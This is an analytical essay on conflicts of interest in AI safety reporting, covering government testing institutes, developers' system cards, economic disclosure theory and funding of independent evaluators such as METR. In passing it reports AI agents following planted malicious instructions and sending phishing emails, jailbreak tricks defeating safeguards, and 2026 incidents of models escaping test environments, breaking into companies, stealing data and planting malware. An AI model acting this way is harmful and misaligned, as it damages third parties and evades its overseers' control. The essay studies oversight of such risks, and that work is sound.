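The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Those built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked on. The DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

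Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to assess both American systems and leading Chinese models, but the instruction to publish covered only the Chinese evaluations. The centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did, but it ran no matching test for American government narratives. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the report a political attack and objected that it had found no back doors or spyware.

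These objections concern what the centre chose to test and how a minister presented the evaluation. They don't show that the scores were wrong, and a second evaluation gives some reason to trust the centre's measurements. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers a newer model and explains the method in more detail. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. To check that it was running the model properly, it repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result.

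The centre combined nine benchmarks into one estimate of ability with a method from school examinations, which treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

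The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Both could be accurate, because the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% | 91% |
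| PortBench (software) | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 71% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the American models in mathematics and science, but did much worse on the software and hacking benchmarks in the lower half of the table, both of which the centre had built. PortBench is private, and the centre had not yet published a full description of it, so outsiders had to take that result largely on trust. Keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training their models on them.

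The best evidence of the centre's honesty is that it published a result its political superiors would not have wanted. It listed among its key findings that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the cost advantage that Lutnick's department had advertised seven months earlier. The centre was also careful in a separate test of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. NIST reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese government talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

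### How the institutes report on American models

The published DeepSeek evaluations use American models as the standard of comparison, so the centre had no need to examine those models' faults at the same length. It has publicly criticised an American model before. In November 2024, under President Joe Biden, the American and British institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had run before that version's release. The American institute found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

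After its name changed, the centre still found faults in American products, but the public could learn about them from the developer. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with another attack could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one working day. Telling the company first was sensible, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It also let OpenAI announce the problem and the repair together, in its own words, an opportunity DeepSeek did not have.

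Access helps explain the difference. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the centre can test them without asking, but it needs an American developer's agreement to see a model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the government early access. An institute that publishes a harsh report might get the next model late or with fewer permissions. Besley and Prat described a government that rewards friendly newspapers with exclusive interviews. Here the developer can reward the institute with early access, which gives the institute a reason to stay friendly.

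The British institute depends on the same kind of cooperation. In 2025 Google told Time magazine that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public. The institute once dealt with this dependence by withholding the names of models it tested. In a May 2024 report, it found that all the models whose safeguards it tested were highly vulnerable to basic tricks, but it identified them only by colour, so readers could not tell which product was worst and avoid it.

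The British institute has since become more open about individual models. In April 2026 it published its own test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. The institute was therefore able to publish an alarming result about an important American model, but Anthropic was itself warning that the model was dangerous and probably didn't mind the report.

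### A secret framework for testing

The American government also keeps the rules for its tests secret. Trump's June executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing models, and the White House finished it around the beginning of August. It had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. The government at first released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the policy only "very partly". In September the two sides agreed on which documents the government would look for. On 30 October the government declined to hand over the key ones, The Information reported.

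The government had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its list:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a draft executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages, almost all emails, telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release

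The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited commercial secrets and legal privilege. The 28 messages draw on developers' confidential customer lists, which a company could reasonably expect officials to protect. They also show that the government has a say in which customers get a new model early, a decision that could be worth a lot of money to a developer. The case for hiding the whole framework is weaker, because a general account of who has to do what, unlike a list of exact test questions, would not help a developer prepare its model to pass. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

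Without those seven pages, outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or what developers are asked to do, and they can't judge whether officials treat companies alike. A captured broadcaster's programmes are still public, so critics can count the minutes given to each party, as researchers did with Hungary's evening news, but nobody outside the government can examine an unpublished test in this way.

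### Whose authority the reader sees

Government testing institutes report their findings first to officials and developers, whereas state television broadcasts to voters. An institute can therefore fail the public without misleading its own government, a distinction that makes little sense for a television channel.

Most readers are more likely to come across the institutes in a developer's system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that both institutes had tested the model before release for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The passage listed the subjects of the tests but not their results. The institutes don't certify models, and in their joint reports of 2024 they warned readers against treating the findings as a verdict on safety. But a hospital manager who read only the card might reasonably, though wrongly, assume that two governments had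 approved the model.

A developer can benefit from a public body's reputation in this way without saying anything false or having any influence over the institute. The risk increases if the institute has stopped publishing its own results, because readers have no official account to compare with the company's. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the problem because the institutes themselves described their methods and the safeguards that failed.

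## What changes when the developer writes its own report

The economic model of media capture was built for newspapers, which give up a story they could have sold when they hide a minister's misconduct. Its predictions change when the publisher is also the subject of the news, because a developer that hides a fault in its own AI model may give up nothing and may keep customers it would otherwise have lost.

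### Silence that nobody has to buy

In Besley and Prat's model, a politician silences n outlets if nτa ≤ r, where a is the value of the story to an outlet that prints it alone, τ is the transaction cost and r is the value of staying in office. For a developer, n is usually 1 because nobody else holds the full test results, and a can be negative because the bad news is about the developer's own product.

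The term a combines a gain and a loss. Let g be what the developer gains by publishing a bad result, such as a reputation for honesty or protection from a later lawsuit, and let d be what it loses in sales and investment. If g is larger than d, the developer wants to publish, and a patron who prefers silence has to make up the difference, at a cost of τ(g − d). If d is larger, the developer stays quiet on its own and the patron pays nothing.

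Suppose again that τ = 2 and that silence is worth r = 100 to the patron. If only one newspaper had a story, and the story was worth 10 to it, the patron would have to spend 20 to silence it. The cost of silencing the developer depends on what the developer itself would gain and lose by publishing.

| Gain from publishing (g) | Loss from publishing (d) | What the developer does by itself | Cost to a patron of reversing it |
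|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | Keeps quiet | 12, to get the result published |
| 15 | 10 | Publishes | 10, to keep the result quiet |
| 70 | 10 | Publishes | 120, to keep the result quiet |

A patron who wants silence would pay 10 but not 120. In the top row, that patron doesn't have to do anything, and anyone who wants the truth published has to pay for it. A newspaper, by contrast, publishes without being paid to, and a patron would have to pay a lot to keep it silent.

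Tobacco companies behaved like the developer in the top row. Hiscott (2025) writes in *Smokescreen* that they spent decades producing research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Their own profits were at stake, so they needed no pressure from an outside patron. Hiscott also cites reports that Meta may have entered a specially tuned model in a public benchmark and released a different one. If the reports are right, Meta's wish to look good is enough to explain what it did, without pressure from an investor.

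Self-interest could also lead a developer to exaggerate a danger in its report rather than hide it. Hiscott mentions a cynical reading of the AI executives who stress the dangers of their technology, which is that they want regulators to see them as the only people who can manage it. On that reading, an alarming result can be more useful to a developer than a dull one.

Setting n at 1 is also a simplification. Employees, outside testers and sometimes accident victims know about bad results too. Each one willing to speak is like another newspaper with the story. If one of them is going to publish anyway, the developer gains little by keeping quiet and may lose its reputation for honesty.

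### When a report counts as captured

A developer can have its own motive for a flattering safety report, so bias is not by itself evidence of capture. A workable definition is therefore that a report is captured when a patron's interest makes it differ from the one the developer would otherwise have issued.

"Otherwise" should mean a case where the developer has the same money, computing power and model, but the patron doesn't care what the report contains. It makes little sense to imagine a developer with no patrons at all, because most developers would not exist without investors and cloud partners. If the text would have been the same when the patron didn't care, the patron hasn't captured the report, however misleading it is.

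This definition covers cases where the patron gives no order. If a writer drops a paragraph about data-centre security because a cloud partner might dislike it, the partner's interest has changed the report, even if nobody at the partner knew the paragraph existed. The definition excludes competition, because a rival is not a patron. It also excludes a manager's fear of bad headlines, unless the manager is worried about how a particular patron will react to them.

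The definition is difficult to apply when a developer and its owner are hard to separate. Elon Musk controls xAI, so no one can compare the report he prefers with the one an independent xAI would prefer. The same problem arises with a laboratory inside a large company, such as Google DeepMind. A researcher can still ask whether such a developer's report is honest, but there is no clear answer to whether it has been captured.

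Patrons can also push a developer to be more candid. An insurer would want to know the most serious risks before setting a price, and a hospital that buys a model wants to know where it fails. Anthropic's new shareholders may already have had this effect, since the legal risk of misleading them is a likely reason the company disclosed its accelerating research when it did. A report that is more candid because of a patron also meets the definition of capture, so anyone who finds that a patron influenced a report still has to establish whether that influence made the report more or less candid.

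In the table's top row, an insurer could get the result published by offering the developer a benefit worth slightly more than 6, perhaps a lower premium. So far this pressure is probably weak. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, which makes it hard for insurance against those risks to develop. An insurer may also be content with a confidential briefing. It needs the facts to set its price but gains little if the public has them too, and published admissions could bring more claims.

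### Why silence should give a developer away

Readers who know that a developer is reporting on itself can allow for it. Economic theory on how far this protects them begins with an optimistic result called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can hide facts about a product but can't lie. Under the right conditions, such a seller reveals everything, because buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing.

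Suppose five developers have tested their models for safety, and the models scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer got which, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 60, from everyone. The developers with 80 and 100 can charge more by publishing, so they do, and that lowers what buyers expect of the rest to 40.

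| Still silent | Score buyers expect from a silent developer | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 and 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer is still silent at the end, and it gains nothing, because buyers have worked out its score.

Milgrom proved the result for a salesman with any number of facts to reveal or hide. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. Rational buyers are right on average, so they could overrate some products only if they underrated others. Since no product is underrated, none is overrated, and the buyer's opinion always matches the facts.

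The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a salesman says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer concludes that the product barely meets it. Likewise, if a developer reports in its system card only that a model stayed below the danger level for biological weapons, a sceptical reader should assume that the model came very close.

### Why readers often can't rely on it

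Unravelling starts when the seller with the best product proves its quality. It never starts in Besley and Prat's model, because newspapers can find proof of misconduct but not of good conduct. To voters, an honest politician therefore looks the same as a dishonest one whose misconduct the press has hidden. Voters who hear nothing have no reason to prefer an unknown challenger, so they keep the incumbent.

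A developer reporting on safety is closer to the politician's position than the salesman's, because it can prove that a test found nothing but not that there was nothing to find. The developer of a safe model and the developer of a carelessly tested one may therefore publish the same clean result.

Buyers also have to know when something is missing. Milgrom admitted that the model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect check whether a seller has reported everything. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding news from one who has none.

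In the example with five scores, suppose each developer had only an even chance of having run the test. Buyers would expect a score of 60 from a developer that hadn't run it. If the developers with 20 and 40 stay silent, buyers can't tell them from the untested ones and should expect about 51 from any silent developer. That is more than 20 or 40, so those two are better off staying silent, while the developer with 60 still publishes. If buyers knew that nine in ten developers had run the test, they would expect only about 34 from a silent one, and the developer with 40 would publish too. A public list of the tests each developer had run would therefore put pressure on developers to publish their results, even if the list left out the scores.

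Disclosure can also harm the developer that publishes. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when publishing has a fixed cost, companies disclose only their better news, and a higher cost means the news has to be better still. If publishing did each developer harm equivalent to 15 points, the unravelling in the table would stop one step early, and the developers at 20 and 40 would both stay silent. At 25 points, the developer at 60 would stay silent too. For a safety report, the harm might come from details that help attackers or rivals. Readers can't observe that harm, so a developer with an embarrassing result can claim that it would be large.

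Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a later result of Verrecchia's that a company with more precise information publishes more, because it loses more by withholding it. Many safety tests are far from precise. A developer that has found only a doubtful sign of deception in its model risks less by leaving it out of its report than one with a clear measurement.

Even a reader who has every result may not have time to take them all in. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only k facts out of a larger number, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the k most favourable. The buyer correctly assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported, but can't tell whether the omitted facts are nearly as good or terrible. A developer can do much the same by choosing the most favourable results for the summary of a two-hundred-page system card.

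### Claims that nobody can check

In these models, sellers can't lie. Some parts of a safety report come close to meeting that condition, because anyone with access to the AI model can repeat a benchmark and compare the scores. Other parts don't, such as a statement that the company's experts judged the AI model's help with a weapon to be insignificant.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and can say anything without penalty. The sender still conveys some information, but only a rough range instead of the exact value. The range can be narrower when their interests are closer.

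In the usual textbook version, a model's safety is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Readers want an accurate estimate, while the developer wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the readers' estimate and the one that side wants. The developer can then send at most two believable messages, in effect "below 30" and "above 30", which lead readers to estimate the midpoints, 15 and 65. A developer whose model is exactly at 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. With a finer scale, developers just below a boundary would claim the category above, and readers would stop believing it.

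If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, it could use five categories. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, readers would learn nothing from any message.

Anthropic's risk ratings, such as "very low" and "low", look like categories of this kind. The theory may explain them, but a careful company might choose the same words because nobody can put an exact number on such a risk. The theory also suggests that a patron who gives a developer more reason to exaggerate may make its reports vaguer rather than more favorable, because readers discount anything more specific.

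Real reports mix claims that readers can check with claims that they can't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats fully checkable claims and claims that anyone can make falsely without penalty as the two ends of a continuum. Laws can move a safety report along it. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes it riskier for a developer to publish a false expert judgement, even though it gives readers no way to check that judgement.

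### An experiment with silence

All these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from what they see. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses.

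Senders showed their favourable numbers and hid their unfavourable ones. If every receiver had treated silence as a 1, senders with anything higher would have done best to reveal it, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers. Senders also stated what they expected receivers to do and were right on average, so they had good reason to think that hiding would work.

Senders gain by hiding low numbers because receivers are too trusting. In an invented example, senders hide every 1 and 2, so a hidden number averages 1.5, but receivers guess 2.5. A sender with a 1 then gains 1.5 points by hiding it and a sender with a 2 gains half a point, while a sender with a 3 still does better to reveal it.

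A system card is much more complex than a game with five numbers, and an insurer's analyst is presumably more suspicious than a laboratory volunteer. But Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism where players did not get repeated feedback, and most readers of safety reports get hardly any. A receiver in the laboratory can be told the number at the end of a round, whereas someone who reads that a model passed its tests may never learn what the developer left out, and so has little chance to become more suspicious.

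### What developers admitted in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. According to Freedman and Hadfield, one of the models was already in public use and another was still in testing. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

The announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. It found that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access some months earlier, and that its models had then broken into three other companies. In one case the models had stolen data and in another they had planted malware, and nobody had detected either at the time. Anthropic published these findings too, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own soon afterwards.

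Freedman and Hadfield credit the companies for speaking up, but argue that the public knows about the failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. No independent body would have discovered the incidents or required their disclosure. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill that would create independent verifiers, which gives them a reason to stress how badly self-reporting works. Their description of OpenAI's choice also needs qualifying, because the security team at Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed suspicious activity itself. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have spoken first, so even a secretive company might have published in OpenAI's position.

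Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to publish bad news. The company had to look for the break-ins before it could report them, and no outsider seems to have been about to reveal them. It published about three months before it filed to sell shares to the public, when it had a lot to lose. It also had selfish reasons to publish. The three companies might have discovered the break-ins later, and hiding the data theft would have looked much worse than admitting it. OpenAI had also made its announcement first, which made Anthropic's disclosure less embarrassing.

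A business customer who reads that a developer failed to notice its own models planting malware is unlikely to trust that developer with the problem. So the cynical explanation, that developers stress danger to make themselves look indispensable, doesn't fit these cases well. It better explains an announcement that a model has become dangerously good at hacking.

None of this shows that the companies disclosed everything. If the allegations in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are accurate, a company can report a famous failure candidly and still omit most of the others. In that case, readers who took the July announcement as a sign of general openness would have made the same mistake as the receivers in the experiment.

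Anthropic's case also shows that an honest developer can publish an incomplete report. The company didn't know about the break-ins until it searched its records, so it couldn't have reported them earlier. Readers of its earlier reports couldn't have told whether there had been no incidents or the company hadn't found them. The same is now true of developers that have reported no incidents. Under strict unravelling, readers would assume the worst of these developers, which would be unfair to a careful company whose models had never escaped but which couldn't prove it.

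The disclosures rule out very little about patrons' influence. They show that investors and cloud partners did not stop some very bad news from coming out, either because they couldn't or because they never tried. Captured newspapers print bad news too, as Népszava did. A patron with limited influence would do better to use it to suppress facts that no victim or investigator was likely to uncover.

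### Comparing reports before and after a deal

To separate capture from self-interest, a researcher needs a case where the patron's interest changes but the developer's does not. The Hungarian study of advertising found several such cases, and an investment or a government contract might provide one for AI. If a developer's reports became more reassuring just after it signed with a new cloud partner, while a competitor's stayed the same, the partner would be a plausible cause.

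Comparing a developer's safety reports from before and after a deal requires the date the developer first expected the deal, which may be months before the public heard of it. It also requires a consistent count of unfavourable findings, preferably by readers who don't know which reports came before the deal, and a competitor that the deal didn't affect.

The greatest difficulty is that each report describes a different model, so a system card may contain less bad news because a patron wanted it that way or because the new model behaves better. A researcher could partly get around this by retesting the old and new models and measuring how far each report understated the problems the retest found. If that gap widened after the deal, better behaviour would not explain it. Retesting requires access to models that developers often withdraw, and the original test settings, which they seldom publish.

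Developers also publish very few reports, whereas the Hungarian study had more than two decades of monthly records. If a developer issued three system cards before a deal and three after it, every later card might be rosier than every earlier one. Six cards can be divided into two groups of three in twenty ways, so this pattern would occur by chance one time in twenty. If even one card broke the pattern, the evidence would be much weaker.

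### Comparing developers with and without a patron

Another approach is to compare developers that have a given patron with developers that don't, at the same point in time. This requires safety reports on similar models and a list of each developer's investors, suppliers and government contracts, including terms that are usually confidential.

Companies write differently for reasons unrelated to patrons. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, all of which users can run themselves. Nearly every model had a card, but only about three-quarters of the cards had safety-specific fields. The number of safety-related words in a card depended much more on who had made the model than on its popularity, which explained less than 1% of the variation.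 Cards from Meta and Google contained more of these words than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Word counts don't measure honesty, and a card can mention bioweapons without describing any tests. But the study does show that house style is a serious problem for this comparison. If developers with government contracts turned out to write thinner reports, the reason might be their house style rather than the contracts. Causation could also run the other way, because a cautious investor may choose a developer that already publishes a lot.

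It's also hard to find a comparable developer without the patron being studied. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Pentagon gave contracts to four American developers in the same summer. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are similar enough to compare, and only one of them has the patron, that developer has a one-in-three chance of producing the least candid reports even if the patron has no influence.

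Comparing subjects within a single report avoids some of these problems. A developer protecting its own sales can be expected to play down anything that might put off customers. A patron's influence should show mainly in the subjects the patron cares about, such as data-centre security for a cloud partner or targeting errors for a defence ministry. The Argentine study of front pages used a similar check by also looking at scandals that didn't involve the government. To recognise gaps in safety reports, a researcher would need an independent list of what each report ought to have covered.

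A patron's influence would be easiest to detect when the patron and the developer want opposite things. Until April 2026, under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to save money by showing that it had built AGI, while Microsoft stood to lose revenue. If OpenAI had made unusually modest claims about a model in that period, Microsoft's interest might have explained them, but OpenAI's own interest under the contract would not have. OpenAI could also have had other reasons for modesty, such as avoiding regulators' attention.

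### Comparing the internal report with the published one

The most direct test is to compare what a developer wrote for itself with what it published. This requires the original test results, the drafts, and the comments that prompted changes between drafts. One altered passage can be enough, so the comparison doesn't require many reports or a second developer.

Outsiders rarely see early drafts of a developer's safety report. California makes developers keep unredacted reports, but these are final versions, so they don't include a sentence that someone deleted from an early draft. Courts and investigators can demand more, but they usually do so after something has gone wrong, so the companies whose documents become public may not be typical.

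A difference between the two versions could also have causes other than capture. OpenAI allegedly admitted more incidents to investigators than it published, which could be explained by embarrassment, legal caution or a judgement that most of the unpublished incidents were trivial. To establish capture, an investigator would have to connect the change to a patron, for example through an email or meeting notes. And if staff had guessed what the patron wanted left out before they began writing, they would have omitted it from the first draft, and the two versions would match.

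Researchers who study the press have occasionally had the records they needed, as when Montesinos filmed himself paying for television coverage in Peru. The equivalent for a safety report would be a dated request from a patron, along with the drafts from the day before and the day after it.

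## Independent evaluators: who pays them and who lets them in

An independent evaluator resembles a newspaper more closely than a developer does, because it reports on someone else's product. It earns a reputation by finding faults that the developer missed or left out, so a developer that wants it to stay silent has to offer it something, as the politician does in Besley and Prat's model. The developer is the patron in this relationship. It controls the models and the internal data, and often has a say in what the evaluator may publish. Few evaluators see internal data, so a developer would have few to win over.

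### Donations and free tokens

METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, refuses cash from developers for its work but accepts free use of their models. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) values the tokens at millions of dollars and argues that an organisation that accepts them is not independent. METR can't spend tokens on salaries, and with five suppliers it could survive losing one, but its research would cost much more without the free tokens.

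Donors connect evaluators to developers less directly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant.

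| Organisation | Where its money comes from | Connection to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus free tokens | Some funding traceable to Coefficient Giving |
| SaferAI, which grades companies' safety practices | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021 |
| Redwood Research, which tests safety methods | Historically Coefficient Giving | That funder's main donor invested in Anthropic |
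| Epoch AI, which measures AI progress | Donations and commissioned work | OpenAI paid for one of its benchmarks |
| Accenture, a consulting firm | Commercial clients | Sells services built on Claude |

According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof. RAND may simply have had few qualified groups to choose from. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with deliberately finding donors outside the usual network, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

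SaferAI's independence from Anthropic looks doubtful. A SaferAI donor owns part of Anthropic, an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. It consistently ranks Anthropic first. But it has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which suggests it isn't trying to please the donor. Its ranking agrees with the Future of Life Institute's, so Anthropic may come first because its rivals do worse.

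A donor can also end an evaluator's work without objecting to anything in it. Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it had $2.9 million in expenses. There is no reason given in the tax filing. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year, so the fall may look worse than it was, but an organisation with so few funders has to consider what they want.

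Anthropic's listing could increase this dependence. At the expected share price, the founders' pledged gifts would be worth roughly $100 billion. If 1% of that went to evaluators, they would receive about $1 billion, which is about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to distribute to all causes in 2026. The value of the gifts would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A ban on equity doesn't apply to an evaluator's donors. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to want Claude to look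 safe, even if it holds no equity in Anthropic and its evaluators work in a separate team.

### The sponsor of FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a developer's money making an evaluator less open involves a mathematics benchmark. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems; earlier models had solved at most 2%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

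Some of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and conceded that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had seen most of the problems and solutions, and had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on them.

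In January 2025 Epoch published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch would withhold. A much higher score on the 250 than on the 50 would suggest that a model had learned the answers. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April, Epoch ran its own test and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different subset of problems in its December test, and the released model was not identical to the one tested then, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show that anybody cheated.

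OpenAI's contract kept readers from learning an embarrassing fact, that OpenAI was Epoch's sponsor, so in this case the developer's influence on what an evaluator published is documented. Until 20 December, readers didn't know about the conflict of interest and could not allow for it. The hidden fact was not a test result, however, and once the relationship was public, Epoch published a figure much less flattering than OpenAI's.

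### Access that a company can withdraw

Evaluators have no general legal right to see an unreleased model or a developer's internal records. The developer decides whom to invite and for how long. When METR tested o3 in early 2025, it warned that the model might be capable of more than the test showed, because METR had relatively little time and gave the model only simple tools.

Anthropic has since offered far more. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees desks, company equipment, internal tools and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside banks.

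Gyges finds the comparison with bank examiners absurd, because an examiner works for the government and the bank can't make one leave. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges doubts that METR could record what the company does, let alone restrain it. The objection about power is correct, but the one about staff numbers is weaker, because an outsider can be useful without watching everything.

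The prospect of an outside reader led Anthropic to search its records again before METR had read any of them. Anthropic had found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

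Like government testing institutes, evaluators have a reason to stay friendly with developers to keep their access. METR's experience so far suggests that criticism doesn't always reduce access, since METR severely criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026 and had much deeper access by October. But outsiders can't tell which organisations Anthropic decided not to invite, or whether any of them would have been tougher.

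### A small profession

Evaluators hire from the same few hundred specialists as developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees.

Gyges treats this as the most serious charge and argues that an accounting firm with comparable ties to a client would have to decline the audit. The polemic gives no example of a friendship that changed a finding, and sharing a building can also help an evaluator hear about problems. But friendships may affect how much benefit of the doubt an evaluator gives in unclear cases, which are common in this work.

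The prospect of a job at a developer probably influences an evaluator's staff more than existing friendships do. Developers can offer them equity that no nonprofit can match. An employee who hopes for such an offer may choose a less awkward question to study, without suppressing any findings. METR could forbid its staff to join a company they had recently reviewed, but it would then struggle to hire, since the same people could work for the developer straight away.

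### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff had both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The following March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

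The next review was harsher. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had argued, partly from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously long before fully automating it. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

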